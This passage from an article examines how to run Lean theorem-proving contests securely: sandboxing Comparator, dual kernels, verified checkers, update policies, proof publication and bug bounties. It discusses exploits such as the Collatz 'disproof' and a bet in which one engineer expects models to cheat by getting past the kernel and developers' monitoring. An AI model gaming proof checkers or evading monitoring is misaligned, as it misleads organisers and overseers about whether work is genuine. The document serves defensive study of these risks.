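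The Lean Language Reference adds that Lean's logic must be sound, Comparator must work correctly, and the challenge file must mean what its readers think it means.

The assumptions about the sandbox can fail even if every kernel is perfect. The July documentation recommends starting Comparator with a command that works around a known vulnerability in landrun, its sandbox program at the time, until Linux 7.1 fixes it. The sandbox also let the entrant's code read every file the account could read, so the company should keep unpublished entries and passwords off the machine. That precaution is an inference from the documented permissions.

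lean-eval has since changed its setup. According to LeanEval's guide, Comparator, the exporter and nanoda now come with the Lean release itself, so their versions always match. A different program, bubblewrap, provides the sandbox. Both kernels have to accept every entry, and entrants can't switch one off. Before Comparator starts, the scorer removes the entrant's folders from the list of places where the computer looks for programs, so that an entry cannot plant a fake checker there.

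Comparator was originally meant for the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO). The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, wrote it with feedback from the AIMO team so that Kaggle competitions could reliably evaluate Lean proofs by language models. But human experts grade the AIMO Prize's June 2026 round, which has only six problems, in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and admits only three families of fully open language models. At that size, expert grading is feasible and avoids translating anything into Lean. It would hardly be feasible for lean-eval, which has hundreds of problems.

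### Verified checkers and simpler translations

The Collatz "disproof" violated the assumption that at least one of the two kernels is correct. One possible remedy is a checker with a proof of correctness.

Ramana Kumar's company relies on such a checker, Candle, which he helped to write. It is a version of HOL Light, the proof assistant with the very small kernel, and its developers have a machine-checked proof covering the program down to its machine code. But Candle checks HOL Light proofs, so a contest that switched to it would have to restate its problems in HOL Light's logic and give up Mathlib.

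Mario Carneiro and others are working on a proof that lean4lean, a checker for Lean proofs, is correct. The proof is unfinished, and one of the last missing parts covers nested inductive types, where the Collatz bug was. No complete mathematical description of Lean's logic exists apart from what the kernel accepts, so they also have to write one, and a mistake in it would be a wrong specification.

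Even with a finished proof, users would still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime, because lean4lean runs on them. Its developers also use Lean to check their proof, so a soundness bug in Lean's kernel could in principle let a mistake in the proof through, though an honest project is unlikely to run into one by chance.

Joachim Breitner's tool lean-inductive-models checks only the inductive types in a particular proof, by translating them into simpler definitions. A list of bytes, for example, can be represented by a length and a function that gives the byte at each position. If all the usual rules for lists can be proved for this representation, adding lists to the logic cannot create a new contradiction. The translator does not have to be correct, because a faulty translation would fail the check.

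This covers inductive types, where several of the 2026 bugs were, but not the whole kernel. For the parser contest, a failure in this tool would be a good reason for a person to look at an entry, but not to reject it automatically, since the tool might not support something the entry uses. That is a judgement based on how young these tools are.

In Rute's thread, Elliot Glazer suggested translating the entire proof into Metamath, a much simpler system, inside a virtual machine that would let only the basic proof steps out. Glazer expected that tools Carneiro was working on could make this possible. Niels Voss recommended looking at a related system, Metamath Zero, whose designers planned for hostile users from the start and put trusted statements and untrusted proofs in separate files. Comparator's challenge file gives Lean a similar separation.

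### After an entry passes

The company must fix the versions of Lean, Mathlib and the checkers so that everyone competes under the same conditions, but it must also be able to update them when someone finds a bug. lean-eval supports two Lean versions at a time, each with fixed library versions, and records the Lean version and the exact state of the benchmark with every result. It also numbers the revisions of each statement, so that after a correction it stays clear which statement earlier entrants proved.

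Updates can break honest entries. Lean 4.33.0, which fixed the kernel bugs of that summer, also changed how Lean compares types while it builds a proof, according to its release notes, so some tactics may no longer apply a lemma that they used before. An option restores the old behaviour, but entrants would have to know about it. The same version also made judging fairer in one respect, because earlier kernels gave up on deeply nested proofs at a point that depended on the computer, so the same proof could pass on one machine and fail on another.

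The company could avoid most of this breakage by storing the exported text of each accepted proof along with its source code. After a kernel fix, it could run the new kernel on the stored text without rebuilding the proof. This should work as long as the text format stays compatible, but Lean has changed the format before.

Matching versions can also take time to appear. Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists Comparator releases for Lean 4.32.0 and for the test release 4.33.0-rc1, both from before the Collatz fix. The next listed release, for 4.33.0-rc2, came out on 3 August, six days after Lean 4.32.2, which contained the fix. During those days, an organiser who wanted the repaired kernel probably had to rebuild Comparator without a matching release. Comparator now comes with Lean, so this delay should disappear.

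Publishing the proofs lets outsiders find what the checkers missed. According to its submission terms, LeanEval publishes accepted proofs under an open licence two months after acceptance by default, but entrants who submit from a private repository may keep theirs private. LeanEval stores an encrypted copy of every entry, so its organisers can recheck even private proofs. The AIMO Prize was stricter in 2024 and paid only teams that openly published their code, methods, data and model parameters.

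A contest that pays prizes should publish each proof before paying for it. The week-long hold that Bolton Bailey suggested for TheoremMarketplace would have been long enough to catch the Collatz exploit, but only if the proof had been public during that week. If the parser contest follows lean-eval's two-month schedule, the two months should start when the proof is published, not when Comparator accepts it.

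Results should be provisional until that period ends. lean-eval instead makes successes permanent. LeanEval's *lean-eval-leaderboard* described them in June 2026 as "sticky", meaning that the organisers never change or remove one, even if a later submission from the same user no longer proves the theorem. This protects entrants from losing credit when an update breaks their proof, but taken literally, it would also preserve a success that relied on a kernel bug. A better rule would keep the original record and add a note if a repaired kernel rejects the proof.

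Finally, the company should pay people who report bugs in the checker. TheoremMarketplace set a precedent by offering a play-money bounty on `False`. When the prizes are real money, the reward has to be large enough to compete with what an entrant could gain by using the bug. Suppose a contest has $100,000 in open prizes, and someone who finds a bug expects to be caught four times out of five. Using the bug is worth $20,000 on average, so a purely selfish entrant has no reason to report it for less. The calculation has to use the total of all open prizes because one proof of `False` can win them all. Publication and a waiting period make cheating less profitable, so they reduce the reward the company needs to offer.

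A report is easy to confirm if it includes a proof of `False` that Comparator accepts. The company could also test its own installation before the contest and after every update. Lean Kernel Arena offers an 8.4 MB download of 140 valid and 97 invalid proofs for this purpose.

### What the rules cost

Most of the extra work is in checking each problem's statement, for which the company needs a second specification, a proof that the two specifications are equivalent, a set of examples and an attempted refutation. That is reasonable for one parser with a large prize. For a benchmark with hundreds of problems, organisers may have to use the full procedure only for problems that somebody solves suspiciously quickly.

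Excluding native evaluation makes some honest proofs much harder. The company has little choice, because external checkers have no access to Lean's compiler and so cannot confirm what it computed. Harmonic's proofs for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used native evaluation. Kim Morrison reviewed each use by hand and, in Voss's summary, concluded that they were fine but a bit scary, since the calculations produced internal errors. Comparator would have rejected those proofs if set to allow only the three standard axioms. Entrants also need a clear warning about this rule. Boris Alexeev admitted in the same thread that he had posted proofs with native evaluation without realising it.

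Checking also takes longer, because Comparator builds each entry from scratch and then runs the proof, including the library theorems it depends on, through two kernels. Even a two-line proof can take a while. lean-eval allows each entrant at most four active submissions. It also lets people run the same check on their own computers first, which saves the organisers work. Attackers can use this to test their attacks in advance, but keeping the judge private would not stop them for long, since Comparator and the kernels are public.

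A strict judge can also reject valid proofs. In December 2025, Jason Gross reported on the Lean forum that Comparator crashed on his tests with `Quot.sound`, one of its permitted axioms. Henrik Böving suspected the code that sends proofs back through the kernel, and thought the problem appeared only in very small files. Entrants should therefore be able to appeal, and the scorer should distinguish proofs rejected by the kernel from checker crashes. Glazer had a similar idea for a public website that would check proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and show the first error that invalidated a failed proof.

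### A bet on whether people would notice

If all of this fails and Comparator accepts a false proof, the last safeguard is a person reading it. In September 2026, the engineers Max and Thomas bet on whether experienced Lean users would find the flaw in such a proof within 48 hours.

They agree that models will try to cheat. Max thinks some attempts will succeed because developers have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs. He thinks a model that has learned to get past both the kernel and its developers' monitoring can probably fool people too. Working in computer security has taught him not to rely on guarantees. He mentions Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring cells. A proof about the software would not rule out this attack. He adds that people can write code that is extremely hard for others to understand.

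Thomas thinks such tricks are fragile. A false proof has to look normal however an expert examines it, and Lean offers many ways to examine a proof. For example, the bad definition in Kumar's Collatz proof caused an error when somebody tried to inspect it in the editor. Code that interferes with how Lean processes a file also has to call certain unusual functions, and reviewers can search for those even if the rest of the code is unreadable. He is more worried about a small exploit inside an enormous proof, since a model can easily produce 100 million lines.

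The record so far supports Thomas when a claim is famous. A reader questioned DeepSeek's appendix proofs the day after they appeared on the forum, and Thomas Bloom distinguished the two versions of Erdős problem 124 within hours. Reviewers of the Collatz "disproof" could also tell that it was cheating.

Max's better chance of winning the bet may be a wrong formal statement. The terms count a subtle misspecification as a flaw, and Thomas admits that he has not analysed this in much depth. Faulty specifications can last a long time when nobody has a reason to reread them, as CLEVER's did. A claimed solution to an important problem would give people a reason, but two days is not long to check a statement that relies on thousands of lines of new definitions.

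The bet runs until September 2027, so Thomas cannot have won yet. It also has a gap that matters for contests, because Max can win only if somebody finds the flaw. A false proof whose flaw nobody found during the year would count in Thomas's favour.
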